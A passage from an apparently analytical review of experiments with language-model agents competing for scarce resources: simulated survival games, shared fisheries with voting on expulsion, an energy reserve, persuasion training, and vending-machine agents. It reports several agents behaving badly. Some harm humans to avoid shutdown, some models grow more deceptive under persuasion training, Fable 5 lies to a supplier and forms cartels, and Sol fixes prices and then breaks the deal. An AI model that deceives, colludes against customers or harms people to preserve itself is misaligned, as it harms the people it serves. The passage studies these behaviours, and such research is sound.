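| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
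| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

Mohammadi and Yavari call the first two models "ethical" and the last three "exploitative". They describe a third group, including DeepSeek and again Qwen 2.5 72B, as "context-dependent" because scarcity made their behaviour worse. Supply significantly affected the behaviour of five of the 11 models, but the differences between models were much larger than the effect of scarcity on any one of them.

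Some agents harmed people even in the richest condition. Peace under abundance is weak evidence about w, but harming people for power that an agent doesn't need suggests that it gives them almost no weight or misjudges its needs. Some agents did misjudge their needs. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units and at most nine turns left described its power as "dangerously low". Another, with 29 units, went to the grid on the first turn to "secure a power advantage early in the game", although the rules gave no reward for being ahead.

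Most of the harm under scarcity was unnecessary too. One visit to the grid gave an agent enough power to last the whole run, so four visits would have saved the group even if nobody used the battery. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents averaged 36 visits. The instructions also told agents that their primary goal was to survive and urged them to act rather than keep negotiating, so the study doesn't show that they developed a survival goal of their own.

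Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never used the grid under scarcity, even though more than half of them shut down. This is strong evidence of restraint even at the risk of shutdown, but they may have been following the explicit prohibition rather than weighing the harm to humans. They also never gave each other power. The same version of the model had shared energy in five of six trials in Masumori and Ikegami's world, so the sharing didn't carry over to this one. Giving was harder here because both agents had to be at a particular table, and going there took a turn.

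### Messages about guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to reduce the harm caused by two of the worst models. After an agent used the grid, the program added a message containing the words "I feel a strong sense of guilt" to the agent's next few descriptions. Giving power or spending time at the table could trigger a message about satisfaction. In another version, the instructions described both feelings from the start. The table shows the average number of grid uses under scarcity.

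| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Feelings described from the start | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Satisfaction messages only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt messages only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Both kinds of message | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Both, with a lasting record of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The guilt messages produced most of the improvement. Mohammadi and Yavari argue that messages triggered by an agent's actions work better than instructions given in advance, because agents told about guilt beforehand planned to use the grid first and make amends later. The triggered messages did work better for Qwen under scarcity, but the two methods worked about equally well for Gemini. In the richest condition, the advance instructions reduced grid use in both models more than the two kinds of message did.

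The guilt messages could appear only after an agent had used the grid, so they couldn't prevent the first offence. With the lasting record, the four Qwen agents used the grid 3.9 times between them, or about once each. One use was enough for an agent to survive, so an agent that cared only about survival and calculated its needs correctly could have behaved the same way. An experiment in which agents needed more than one use to survive would test whether the messages still restrained them when restraint threatened their survival.

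## Language-model agents managing a shared fishery

In most of the survival simulations, agents harmed each other through deliberate acts, such as attacking a neighbour, but agents sharing a fishery can ruin each other just by catching slightly too much each month. Researchers have had groups of language models manage such fisheries, let them talk and sometimes pass laws, and then reduced the supply. Most groups failed when fish were scarce, but often for reasons other than greed.

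### GovSim and its doubling rule

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later experiments adapt. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit:

next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

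Catching half the stock therefore keeps it steady. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A group survives if its fishery lasts 12 months.

Even a selfish agent has reason to hold back. If the other four take 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60 in the first month and end the game, but it would get 120 by taking 10 a month for a year. Taking as much as possible is in its interest only if it expects the others to do the same. A surviving fishery is therefore poor evidence that the agents give any weight (w) to each other's catches.

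Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the resource within a month or two. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, survived in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Poor foresight seems to have been a large part of the problem. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch outside a group, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer. Agents survived four months longer on average when the researchers told them how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took it.

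Newer results are better, though partly because the rules made restraint easier. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used the same doubling rule with four agents, and five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, preserved the resource in every run. But each agent also received an equal share of the value of whatever the group left in the pool each round. Taking one more unit earned an agent only 25 cents and cost the other three a total of $2.25, so a w of just over 0.1 was enough to favour restraint, even in an agent that ignored later rounds.

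Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much of the remaining pool as it liked. GPT-4o groups still always survived, but four of the other models, including GPT-5, failed in every run. The king has already seen what the others took, so it can't fear being left with nothing that round. Fear therefore explains a large catch less well here than in the symmetric game.

Training can also make an agent destructive when fish are plentiful. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described people who use AI as either mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. When one agent trained on the documents about exploitation joined four agents that otherwise fished sustainably, all 15 groups ran out of fish early. When the added agent was instead trained on the documents about helping, 14 of 15 groups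 survived. Fish were plentiful in both cases, so the difference came from the training.

### A lake that can't feed everyone

GovSim's agents don't need to eat, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) by Gregory Rehm, five agents each need 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if its savings can't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game. The lake's limit starts at 100, then stays there in one setting and falls over the first few rounds in the other two.

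| Setting | Final limit | Catch the lake can replace | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the tight setting, the surplus from the early rounds just covers the later shortfall, so everyone can live if the group plans ahead and wastes nothing. In the fatal setting, the lake can support exactly four of the five agents, and those four need 28 units in total.

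Half the groups could also make laws, which the agents wrote as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents, create a common treasury or remove a member. The simulation tested each proposal, showed the agents its immediate effects and put it to a majority vote. Rehm ran 40 groups in each condition, five for each of eight models. The table shows the share of groups that reached the twelfth round without anyone starving.

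| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws made no significant difference in the two scarce settings. Even the improvement under abundance is uncertain, because its p-value of .035 rises to .211 once corrected for the six such comparisons Rehm made. The measure also counts a group as successful if it exiled members before they could starve. The only successful group in the fatal setting had removed four of its five agents.

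For the groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini, survival under abundance did not predict survival under scarcity. In the abundant setting they all survived, with or without laws, and their totals imply that every agent took exactly 7 units per round. In the scarce settings they all failed, apparently because they kept doing the same thing. Once the limit is 56, a catch of 35 leaves 21 fish, which grow to 42. Another catch of 35 leaves 7, which grow to 14, enough for only two agents. This could happen without any agent being greedy. To survive, the groups needed to save more while the lake was full or reduce the number of agents to feed.

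### Laws that agents proposed and then rejected

Across the three settings, 16.9% of the laws agents proposed would have immediately removed a named member. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Laws that would remove someone only if a future condition was met passed more often.

To find out why, Rehm took one such law from a run and put versions of it to voters in a controlled test. When the law would remove someone at once and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% voted for it. When the removal would happen only if the stock fell further, and the ballot named nobody, 54.7% did. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the deferred law, so most had noticed it. A follow-up test separated the effect of deferring the removal from the effect of not naming the victim.

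| | Ballot names the victim | Ballot doesn't name the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal later | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delaying a removal raised support for it more than leaving the victim unnamed did. Naming the victim of a later removal reduced support by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter, compared with 5.5 points when it was someone else. The effect of naming therefore looks largely like self-interest, but the effect of delay needs another explanation. Agents may have voted as if the condition for removal would never be met, or they may have approved a general rule more readily than an immediate expulsion.

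Agents also had good reason to reject some of the laws. Of 118 proposals in the fatal setting that named victims, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, although removing one early would have been enough. Agents who would have been spared voted for these 91 proposals only 18% of the time, and those facing removal did so 6% of the time.

### More thinking, a dictator and a reserve

Rehm changed the fatal setting in three ways, which help to separate unwillingness from poor foresight and from the voting rule.

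The first was to let models reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions. The number of groups that survived without starvation rose from one in 40 to 11, but all 11 did so by removing members. The share of removal laws that passed rose from 3% to 30%. The lake and the voting rule hadn't changed, so part of the original failure probably came from too little reasoning.

In the second variation, one agent could enact laws alone. Every removal law then took effect, but only six groups survived, so majority voting can't have been the only obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because agents with this power enacted fewer laws of all kinds than voters who reasoned at length, and because a law can come too late to help.

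The third variation gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. The lake falls 7 units short of the group's needs each round, or at most 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could keep everyone alive, but agents still had to pass a law to share it out. Again, 11 groups survived, but this time ten of them kept all five members, and proposals to remove anyone almost disappeared. The surviving groups were all five running on Qwen 3.5 Flash and three each running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. No group running on the other five models survived.

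The last result is the clearest failure of organisation, because 29 of 40 groups failed to share the treasury even though everyone could have survived and sharing required no one to give up their place.

### Voting for one's own removal

Rehm also asked models to vote on a law that would remove one agent, either the voter or a peer. In the fatal setting, Rehm told them on the ballot that even the best use of the lake would yield 364 fish over 12 rounds, while five agents needed 420 and four needed 336. Poor foresight is therefore a less convincing explanation for a "no" vote here than in the full game.

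An agent would need only a little concern for the others to give up its place. If all five stay and keep eating, the stock falls from 56 to 42 to 14, and most of them starve in the third round. An agent that leaves at the start loses two or three rounds of survival, while each of the other four can gain nine or ten, so a w of less than 0.1 is enough to justify leaving. A purely selfish agent would refuse to leave but would vote to remove another agent.

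Without further guidance, models accepted their own removal 4% of the time under abundance, when it would have helped nobody, and 34% of the time in the fatal setting. Adding a note about duty to the community to the instructions raised the fatal-setting figure to 91%, while a note telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. Both notes have four sentences, although Rehm's abstract describes the framing as a single sentence. The note about duty did more than encourage concern for others, because it also endorsed removing members and promised that sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival".

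A model whose answer changes this much can hardly have a fixed w that its developers could measure once and rely on. It may have several patterns of behaviour, with the instructions determining which one appears. But circumstances still mattered. The note about duty made little difference under abundance, where leaving would have been pointless.

Procedure also affected votes. Support for removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points when a note required evidence of wrongdoing and a prior warning, and the law voters were shown provided neither. A note stating that the removed agent would not survive for long reduced support by only 10 points.

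### What counts as cooperation when not everyone can survive

Cooperating can mean benefiting the group or sparing each of its members, and in the fatal setting these can require opposite votes. An agent that weighed everyone's survival equally would vote to remove one member, even itself, so that the other four could live. An agent with a firm rule against expelling the innocent would vote no, and all five might starve. Both could be acting out of concern for others. A selfish agent could also cast either vote, depending on whether it was the member to be removed.

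A tally of votes to remove peers is therefore a poor measure of cooperation in such a shortage. Votes for one's own removal are more informative, since a selfish agent has no reason to cast one, and so is the method for choosing whom to remove. A lottery, a request for volunteers and a law written to protect its author can all leave four survivors, but they reflect very different attitudes toward the agent who is removed. In the fatal setting, only one law that removed several named agents passed. It was described in its own text as a "fair lottery", although its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game.

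Hume thought that the rules of justice stop applying in a shipwreck, and we may not want to call someone uncooperative for refusing to give up a place in the lifeboat. Shortages that everyone can survive avoid this problem, because agents only have to accept less for a while.

### A shortage that everyone could survive

The main experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* created a shortage of this kind. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve and could not communicate. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve per round to meet their usual demand. The researchers kept this need constant and changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

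All three model families kept the reserve healthy when it could regenerate at most 13.75 or 11 kWh per round. When the maximum was 10 kWh, they began to run it down, and at 9.17 kWh they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The researchers calculated that the agents could have preserved the reserve by switching off some of their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

They also calculated how selfish agents would act if they planned well. Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95, which makes electricity ten rounds away worth about 60% as much as electricity now, preserved the reserve at every refill rate. Those with a factor of 0.90, which lowers that figure to 35%, depleted it in both shortages. The language models' results were close to those of the less patient agents. Since selfish agents could preserve the reserve if they were patient enough, a lack of concern for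 others can't fully explain the language models' failure.

If the models overused the reserve only because they hadn't thought ahead, more reasoning should have helped. It greatly reduced overuse for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3. The researchers acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refilled and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. The models did not vote, so voting cannot explain the overuse, though a vote on binding limits might have reduced it.

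*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) used a comparable task, harvesting apples. Human groups usually left some apples to regrow, while groups of language models stripped the trees. When the researchers slowed regrowth and made the game four times as long, people still sustained the orchard. Only people played this harsher version, because the models had already failed the easier one.

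### Altruistic and selfish agents in rich and harsh environments

In all of these fisheries, the agents were told how the resource behaved. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, instead had agents learn the consequences of their actions from experience. They also varied the environment and the agents' starting attitudes. Fish could multiply three times as fast in the rich environment as in the harsh one. "Altruistic" agents began with a principle such as preserving the lake for future generations, and "selfish" ones with a principle such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

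In the harsh environment, groups running on larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Groups running on smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting principle. The smaller models may have had a disposition to conserve the fish but lacked the ability to work out how.

In the rich environment, smaller models did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Those altruistic agents were too cautious for their surroundings, but a researcher who looked only at survival might conclude that they were less cooperative. The same principle helped some models in one environment and harmed different models in the other, so we can't use results from one level of supply to predict which attitude will work at another. No group moved between the two environments.

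Voting worked better here than in Rehm's fatal setting. Each round, agents proposed a rule for the group in ordinary language and voted on it. They could also see how well some of the others were doing and adopt their habits. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from each other lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only vote lasted 38 rounds when they started out selfish. Learning from others without a shared rule helped little, perhaps because the agents that looked most successful were often overfishing. Voting may have helped here because it set general expectations and didn't require anyone to leave.

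### Agents that don't respond to the stakes

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether agents in a shortage reconsider what to do, using a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability that the researchers set in advance.

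An equal share of the target is 20 units. At a 90% risk, each player keeps 20 units if everyone contributes that share, compared with an expected 4 if no one contributes. At a 10% risk, players in a group that contributes nothing expect to keep 36 each, so reaching the target makes everyone worse off on average. When people played by the same rules in an earlier experiment, half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

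Four of the five language models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, even though this helped nobody. In a second version, the researchers used neutral wording and told agents that only their own cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per agent.

| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | 10% risk, same instruction | 90% risk, same instruction |
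|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

No value of w can explain contributions at zero risk, because they cost the giver something and benefit no one. They fit a fixed habit of paying a fair share, which most of the models gave up at zero risk once they had a stated goal. Poor understanding is only part of the explanation. In separate questions, three models mostly identified which strategy would pay better at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. (A very cautious agent might pay 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, but not to avoid a 0% chance.)

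The models did respond somewhat to their partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, almost entirely stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. But when agents contribute exactly their fair share, the group misses its target if one partner contributes less. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. Huynh and colleagues then replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped the last contribution, and only 11 of 30 groups reached it.

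This kind of habit could also look like cooperation breaking down in a shortage. In the harshest energy condition, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged about 11 kWh per round, almost exactly their usual need. They may have been drawing as much as they would have if energy were plentiful, even though the reserve could no longer replace it. To distinguish this habit from a turn towards selfishness, researchers need to compare what each agent takes before and after the supply falls, as well as how much of the resource is left.

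## Language-model agents competing for capacity and customers

Sellers can compete for customers while all of them have plenty of stock, so experiments with them come closer to isolating the effect of rivalry than experiments with a shrinking fishery, which combine rivalry with shortage. However, the sellers often harm customers rather than each other.

### Training models to win over an audience

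El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to be more persuasive. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The training had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event, along with its reasoning.
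2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personalities, read both messages and each chose one.
3. The researchers discarded the less popular message and trained the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning behind it.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages.

Training made the models slightly more successful. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time. Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

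El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
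| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the large relative increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 40%, or about four more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The Llama model with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

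The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch an invented detail. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A false selling point like this could win a customer without any penalty for the seller.

But deception didn't always rise with success. When Qwen trained without text feedback, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.1% of the time. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Some of the changes may therefore have come from retraining in general. El and Zou could have checked this by training other models on randomly chosen messages.

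Honesty seems to have weakened a little because the training rewarded something else, much as cooperative habits faded in models trained on their own scores in bargaining games. But GPT-4o still found no false claims in more than 92% of the trained models' messages of each kind.

### Vending machines that fix prices

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which language models manage vending machines. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

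In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude.

Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower offer from another distributor. In one run, it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". This behaviour is hard to interpret because the model was aware that it was in a simulation. It once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, yet it refused to commit insurance fraud in the same kind of simulation. It finished behind both rivals in the Arena, so its tactics weren't profitable.

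Price-fixing is a form of cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense. A seller that breaks such an agreement betrays its partners but may help customers. One agent did this in a later Arena round between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

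To estimate how much Sol would have had to care about its rivals to keep the agreement, suppose 90 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each serves 30 customers and earns $19.50. If Sol charges $2.14, it serves all 90 and earns $57.60. Sol gains $38.10 and its rivals lose $39 between them, so it would keep the agreement only if the weight it gave their profits relative to its own (w) were above about 0.98. Even a fairly generous seller would cut the price, so the cut is weak evidence of how much Sol cares about its rivals. The broken promise is better evidence about its honesty, because Sol had proposed the agreement.

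### Too many agents for the available capacity

Agents can also compete for a service that can handle only a limited number of users at once, such as a wireless channel or a set of charging points. Johnson studied this with seven small language models and a resource that could serve between one and six of them per round. An agent scored a point for requesting access if the number of requests was within capacity, or for holding back if requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

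The models didn't reason about the situation or about each other. Each read a list of recent request totals and predicted the next one. A program then worked out how likely it was, according to that prediction, that demand would stay within capacity:

chance of requesting = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here q is the predicted probability of room, and p is the agent's tendency to follow that prediction. An agent with p = 1 requests access when it expects room, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared identical and varied models, then let the agents adjust p based on their results and form groups with agents of similar p.

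When the ratio of capacity to population, C/N, was below about 0.5, learning agents built on varied models overloaded the resource more often than agents that requested access at random with probability C/N. Above 0.5, the learning agents almost never overloaded it. Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a C/N of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

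The reason is that agents with a similar p tend to act together. The seven agents usually split into two blocs of three and one agent on its own. As a simplified example, suppose the two blocs take turns requesting access, so that demand is always 3 or 4. This overloads a capacity of 2 in every round and a capacity of 4 in none. Agents choosing at random with probability C/N would overload those capacities about 32% and 36% of the time. The same pattern of behaviour is therefore worse than chance in one case and better in the other. (The random agents also had an advantage, because the researcher used the true capacity to set how often they made requests.)

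Johnson compares the blocs to the tribes in *Lord of the Flies* and reports that some agents profited while the system failed. With a capacity of 1, the resource was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet agents that tended to follow their predictions won 84.2% of rounds. No agent could win by requesting access during an overload, so most of these wins must have come from holding back when too many others requested access.

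Overload in this game therefore isn't evidence of ill will. Agents that cared about each other as much as about themselves (w = 1) would face the same problem if they all reasoned alike and couldn't agree on who should go first, just as two polite people in a corridor can keep stepping to the same side.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid this. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave commercial language models a similar task with three or four agents and told them both the capacity and the number of players. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Random choice would overload it in about 26% of rounds with three agents and a capacity of 1, and about 31% with four agents and a capacity of 2. The comparison between larger and smaller models is uncertain because other conditions also varied, but both did much worse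 than chance. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents reasoning in similar ways from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time.

### A server that starts working again

Agents can also fail to use new capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language-model agents sent jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round throughout. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could process six per round, but the status report still listed it as unavailable.

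In one test, the agents had so far used only server B. Without an explanation of how server A might recover, none of them tried it in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word description of how server A's capacity could change, along with a more detailed status report, raised the share trying it to 58% for GPT-6 Luna and 99% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without that information, the agents had no reason to think that conditions had improved, but an observer who saw only the first result could mistake their behavior for a lasting habit developed under scarcity.

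The researchers then gave nine agents evidence that server A was working, with one round left before the deadline. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is:

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. Instead, nearly all agents running on four of the five models chose A, completing about six jobs and leaving B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents leaned towards B and completed 4.9 jobs.

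Selfishness can't explain the crowding at A, even though each agent's goal was to complete its own job. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B, so switching to B would help both that agent and the group. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine jobs remained did not fix the crowding.

Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, helped some models. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

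| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini agents used the numbers to make different choices, though their goals hadn't changed. They chose A about equally often whether the numbers were the same or different, so the gain came from agents spreading their choices within each group.

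Luna and Haiku agents also lost no jobs to crowding when there was enough room, with only six remaining, or enough time, with a second round to finish.

### Generosity on an energy budget

In the Energy Society, the simulation by Hansen and colleagues, agents compete for jobs that earn them energy. Each day, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. For each piece of text, the five small models lose energy in proportion to the square root of their size, so a model with 9 billion parameters loses 1.5 times as much as one with 4 billion. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

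The researchers told agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of the group. With 12 jobs available each day, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any, while those told to maximise the group's total often did. Most donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy.

These gifts were generous but served the stated goal poorly. The two largest models earned only about 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so reviving them tended to reduce the group's total. Agents that planned well and cared only about that total would usually have left them switched off. The donors may have been following a norm of rescuing others.

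When the researchers stopped making larger models use more energy, no agents ran out of energy and none donated under either instruction. Donation counts in this richer setting therefore couldn't distinguish the agents with a group goal from the selfish ones.

The researchers created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per day. The table shows the results for agents with the group goal over 30-day runs.

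| Model | Share of actions that were donations, 12 jobs | Share, 6 jobs | Days active, 12 jobs | Days active, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 29% | 24% | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3% | 3% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9% | 13% | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 13% | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 6% | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Donations continued at a similar rate, and two of the smaller models began earning more energy than they used. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs made it easier to pick a good one. Agents pursuing their own energy still didn't donate.

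The shortage was mild, since six jobs were still enough for each of the five agents to attempt a different one, although only two were high-paying, compared with four in the 12-job runs. Each run also had either 12 or 6 jobs a day from the start, so no agent experienced a cut. The results show that agents with a group goal can keep giving when there is less work, but not that they would do so if there were fewer jobs than agents.

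Rivalry was more visible in the advice that agents could give each other before acting. Agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would force the others to split the reward.

### Institutions that make cooperation pay

If we can't rely on agents to care about each other, we can try to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish ones. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for doing this. They had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Without any of these methods, the newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

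The researchers then added one of four institutions:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, so they can respond to each other's past behaviour.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see what a new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance how it will respond to the number of players who do so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

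The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what would happen if models that earned more became more common.

| Institution | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
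| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, competition between models made cooperation rarer without an institution but nearly universal with repetition, mediation or contracts, because models then did better by cooperating. In El and Zou's experiment, selection favoured messages that appealed to an audience unable to check them. Competitive pressure can therefore weaken or strengthen cooperation, depending on what it rewards. El and Zou applied this pressure by retraining their models, whereas Tewolde and colleagues calculated which of six existing models would spread.

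Reputation helped least, partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. More detailed records made matters worse.

A shortage could affect these institutions differently. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a contract could require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay that cooperator 2. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. If scarcity raises T to 5 and P to 2, the same contract leaves both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Restoring the incentive to cooperate would take a larger payment.

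A mediator could still work after this change without adjustment. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both use it, but defects for a player who uses it alone. When the other player uses the mediator, a selfish player earns 3 by using it too and at most 2 by refusing, even in the shortage. This works as long as mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection and both players trust the mediator to follow its plan. Tewolde and colleagues did not test such a change in payoffs.

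They warn that such institutions can also support collusion. An enforceable contract between the vending machine operators could have kept GPT-5.6 Sol's price at $2.15, protecting its rivals' profits at customers' expense.

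## How to test whether cooperation survives scarcity

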